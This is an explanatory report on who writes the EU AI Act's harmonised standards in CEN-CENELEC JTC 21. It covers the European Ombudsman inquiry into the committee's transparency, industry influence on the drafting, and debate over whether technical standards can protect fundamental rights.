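The experts in JTC 21 decide which value choices to write into the European AI standards and which to leave to providers. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' names or employers. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, the complaint was against the Commission, which had asked them to write the standards.

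### The complaint

The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and open minutes and working documents to the public. It also wanted a better balance between industry and other interests. It based these proposals on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. She put 13 questions to the Commission in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. One concerned the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), in which officials had written that the Commission was "not responsible for the content" of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produce them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent judgments of the EU's Court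 of Justice.

### Two judgments on legal status and free access

*James Elliott Construction* arose from cracks in the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre, which the builder blamed on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. A harmonised standard covered this kind of rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret it. In October 2016, the Court of Justice held that it did. Once the Official Journal publishes the reference to a harmonised standard, the standard has legal effects and forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. The Court also described the Commission's role as "detailed monitoring". But it held that the standard did not bind Irish judges deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract.

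In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright in the documents, which national standards bodies sell. The Court annulled the refusal in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright protects them.

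By this reasoning, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, the quality-management standard it cited in October 2026. The judgment applies less clearly to the records of how JTC 21 wrote the standard. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

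### The Commission's reply and the Ombudsman's decision

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting and review the finished standards, but said it had no power to interfere in their technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

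The officials worked from a checklist that CEN and CENELEC had agreed with the Commission. It requires reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence or resources. These criteria are hard for AI standards to meet. A risk-management standard that lets each provider choose its own acceptable level of risk does not fit the criterion on arbitrary choices well, and a quality-management standard mostly sets requirements for the company.

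The Commission conceded little on openness. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the rules for expert groups, which require experts to have no conflict of interest. Applying them would exclude companies that sell AI, along with much of the technical knowledge the committee needs.

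That is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but publishing an expert's employer would not exclude anyone. The commercial argument is stronger for draft texts than for names, because CEN and CENELEC do not sell lists of participants. The Commission's earlier response also mentioned data protection, which CEN and CENELEC could address by publishing the number of experts from each company without naming the experts.

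The Commission said it could not supply the affiliations itself because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to the committee's folders on that platform, and the Commission had told the group that members could read the minutes there. When the group asked for the minutes in 2025, officials replied that their department did not receive them directly. Both statements can be true, since CEN and CENELEC control the platform. The Commission was nevertheless monitoring the committee without an official record of who employed its members.

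CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached. Under their rules, working documents "should not be made available" outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. They pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more to inform the public than was customary for other standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

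Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was reviewing the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

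Two days later, the European Ombudsman publicised the request in a press notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot give the Commission orders, and the Commission can only put pressure on CEN and CENELEC, so publication of the affiliations still depends largely on the two organisations.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list to work from, so it compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles, then added others whom posts or conference biographies described as involved, which gave a total of 143 people.

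| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one expert each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four.

The method relies on what people say about themselves. A consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias between groups. The list is also incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 on the list, the share working for companies or consultancies would be between 39% and 68%, depending on how many of the missing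 57 did.

The Commission's account of who takes part has changed. In January 2025, it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. A year later, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on the committee's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or how they described themselves.

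The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, corporations would account for only 38% of the campaigners' sample. A consultant might be independent or working for a large technology company, and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. The dispute over numbers therefore depends on information that the group wanted the Commission to publish.

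### From seats to influence

A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies, each of which sends experts to JTC 21 and has its own vote on the drafts. A head count therefore can't show who shapes the text. An expert told the campaigners about people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager. They voiced very similar opinions, which other participants would see as agreement between seven countries.

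Industry is also well represented on the national committees that decide how to vote. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, puts the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A delegation leader has to present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence the committee while it forms that position.

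A few people do much of the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about 20 members followed it and at most five wrote the standards. In such a small group, one well-paid expert with time to draft text can have more influence than a dozen who only attend meetings.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a campaign group that interviewed just over ten people, some of them anonymously. The Commission argues in its defence that standards are highly technical and that companies will be their main users. That justifies a large role for industry in deciding how to test a system, but it doesn't explain why industry should have as much influence over how much harm is acceptable.

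### Fees, time and votes

Small firms, unions and consumer groups face several obstacles to helping write standards. National bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel. Meetings and comments can amount to a full-time job, according to ETUC. Newcomers also have to learn the procedure from people who have used it for decades. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months to get access to the documents.

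Regulation 1025/2012, the main EU law on standardisation, gives four kinds of interest a right to take part, each represented by one organisation. The table shows the average EU grants that the European Commission reports for these organisations. The grants have to cover all their standardisation work, from toys to machinery.

| Organisation | Represents | Average grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million |
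| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The four can argue in the working groups, where the experts look for consensus, but only national bodies can vote on drafts. A union that loses a working-group argument about monitoring workers would have to persuade national committees one by one, often with less money than the companies opposing it.

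They still have some influence. SBS, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafts some of the most important standards, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. In January 2023, SBS and ETUC set up a task group on inclusiveness within JTC 21. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly just follows the work. Other organisations, including Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights, also take part. The Commission says that far more experts in law and fundamental rights are involved than in other safety standards.

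In June 2025, a Commission evaluation of the regulation found that EU funding offset most of the four organisations' costs. More funding would help a union hire an expert but would not give it voting rights. The evaluation also found that long procedures, the standards bodies' governance and a lack of standardisation skills made it hard for the organisations to contribute.

### European rules and international drafts

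Much of what JTC 21 discusses began at ISO and IEC. Under agreements with them, CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards that meet European legal and market needs. A company can then design and test a product once for many countries.

Whoever writes the international text therefore often writes Europe's first draft. More than a third of the documents that JTC 21 was developing in 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC documents, and six of those editors represented companies. A manager at Huawei chaired SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee responsible for AI. The four organisations with a right to take part in European work have no automatic place at ISO and IEC, and would need about twice the resources to work at both levels.

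The two sides clashed over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that companies can already be certified to. An expert active in both committees described a strong push from American technology companies to make it the European quality-management standard. Its editor at SC 42 worked for Microsoft and also edited the corresponding European project. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 was about organisations, whereas the AI Act is about products. The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest from scratch. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

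A second dispute was over the meaning of risk. International AI standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's goals, whether good or bad. A company using that definition could weigh harm to job applicants against its own profits. The AI Act addresses harm to people, and the European Commission cited this mismatch to the campaigners as one reason ISO/IEC 42001 did not suit the Act.

The international approach did not prevail in either case. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 as a separate standard, and its draft on risk management uses a definition based on harm. So the best-documented disputes are poor evidence that large companies control the committee, though they show how long a well-resourced minority or majority can delay its work. Some interviewees suspected that companies had welcomed the delay, but the campaigners published no direct evidence of this.

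Companies may have more influence on how strict a standard is. The same expert said that lobbying had often kept international documents to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. The chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, also observed that many participants prefer standards that describe best practice to ones that an authority can enforce. But not every international text is weak or one-sided. The Commission notes that European experts helped write many of them, and CEN and CENELEC can still submit suitable ones for approval.

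### The argument that standards cannot certify respect for rights

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that a technical standard can certify that a product is safe but not that it respects fundamental rights. They therefore doubt that any committee could write adequate standards, whereas the campaigners' complaint suggests that a more open and balanced one could.

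Their argument starts from the division of labour in EU product law, under which standards bodies decide only the technical means of meeting the law's requirements. Regulation 1025/2012 mentions health, safety and the environment among the subjects a technical specification can cover, but not fundamental rights. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards and the CE mark to protect fundamental rights as well.

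The next premise is that whether someone's rights have been violated depends on the circumstances. One example is software that watches students through their webcams during exams. Suppose one student could have sat the exam on campus but preferred to stay at home, while another had to sit it at home, in a bedroom shared with a sick relative who appears in the recording. The software is the same and makes the same number of errors, but the second student has a much stronger privacy complaint. Safety depends less on such details, since a plug that doesn't overheat in one student's room is unlikely to overheat in the other's.

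Rights also conflict, and someone has to balance them. The university has an interest in honest exams, and so do the students who don't cheat. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction on a right must be necessary and proportionate. That depends on what the university wanted to achieve, what else it could have done and how much the student lost. Legislators make such judgements in general terms and judges make them in particular cases, but engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to do either.

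If these premises hold, complying with a standard cannot show that a provider's system respects rights. The provider finishes its assessment before the system reaches most of the people it will affect, so neither the provider nor an outside assessor knows the facts that a judge would need.

Defenders of the European system can reply that it gives standards only a limited role. The presumption of conformity covers only the Act's requirements, such as managing risks and keeping logs. A student could still sue the university for violating her privacy, and a judge could rule in her favour even if the provider had followed every standard. *James Elliott* supports this reply to some extent, since the Irish court remained free to decide whether the supplier had broken its contract. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard that the Commission has cited.

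Courts have the final say, but few people take a case to them. A student who fails an exam may not know how the software worked or have the money to sue. Gornet and Maxwell also stress that harmonised standards are voluntary in theory, but companies find it very difficult to prove compliance any other way. The standard will therefore influence most systems more than court judgments will.

Another reply is that safety standards also involve value judgements, since someone has to decide how many injuries are acceptable. This makes the distinction between safety and rights less sharp, although a committee can still set a limit for burns with less controversy than a limit for surveillance.

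The argument also allows for tests that a system can fail. If the exam program wrongly flagged dark-skinned students ten times as often as others, probably no context would excuse it, so a standard could set a limit that rules out such disparities. Failing the test would be strong evidence of a violation, though a pass would show only that the assessor had not found that particular problem.

Gornet and Maxwell accept that standards are important for encouraging good practice. A standard can require a provider to keep the logs that a judge will later need, test for differences between groups, and give people a way to complain. Their conclusion is therefore more about what a certificate means than whether the standards should exist.

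The dispute exposes a weakness in the Commission's position. When the campaigners asked whether private bodies should handle rights at all, the Commission replied that experts in fundamental rights were helping to write the standards. They might notice the student with the shared bedroom and add a safeguard. But even a committee made up entirely of human rights lawyers would still have to write standards for cases it had not seen.

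### Who else could make the value choices

Wider participation would be the smallest change. It would bring missing knowledge into the drafting, such as how a monitoring system affects people at work, but it wouldn't change who decides. CEN and CENELEC or the legislature would have to give societal groups a vote to do that, and somebody would still have to choose which unions or consumer groups speak for everyone else.

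Publishing affiliations and minutes would let outsiders see how the committee uses its powers, without changing them. A journalist could find out whether seven national experts worked for one company, and a member of the European Parliament deciding whether to object could see who had proposed removing a requirement. Experts might speak less frankly if the minutes named them. CEN and CENELEC could avoid most of this problem by publishing affiliations and the reasons for major decisions, without recording who said what.

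A more radical option is for the Commission to write the rules itself by adopting common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act. Providers who follow them get the same presumption of conformity as those who follow harmonised standards. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that the legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw propose using common specifications for digital products and services that attract significant political disagreement.

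Common specifications written by the Commission would give the value choices a better democratic basis, because the Commission answers to the European Parliament and member states vote on the specifications. Companies could still lobby officials, and the Commission would need far more technical staff than the dozen officials who reviewed the drafts, or it would end up relying on the same industry experts. In February 2026, it said it had no plans to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

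Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then all at the University of Oxford, proposed a different solution called "ethical disclosure by default". A standards committee would specify the minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and leave people closer to each use to decide what fairness requires. The maker of the exam software, for instance, would have to publish the software's rate of wrongful flags for each group of students and explain which differences it had accepted. A university and its students' union could then decide whether the software was fair enough for their exams.

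Of these remedies, only disclosure responds directly to the argument about context, because it moves the decision to people who know the circumstances. But it works badly if those people cannot refuse the system. A university can choose another supplier, but job applicants and people claiming benefits usually have to accept whatever system the organisation uses. A limit set by a public authority would protect them better.
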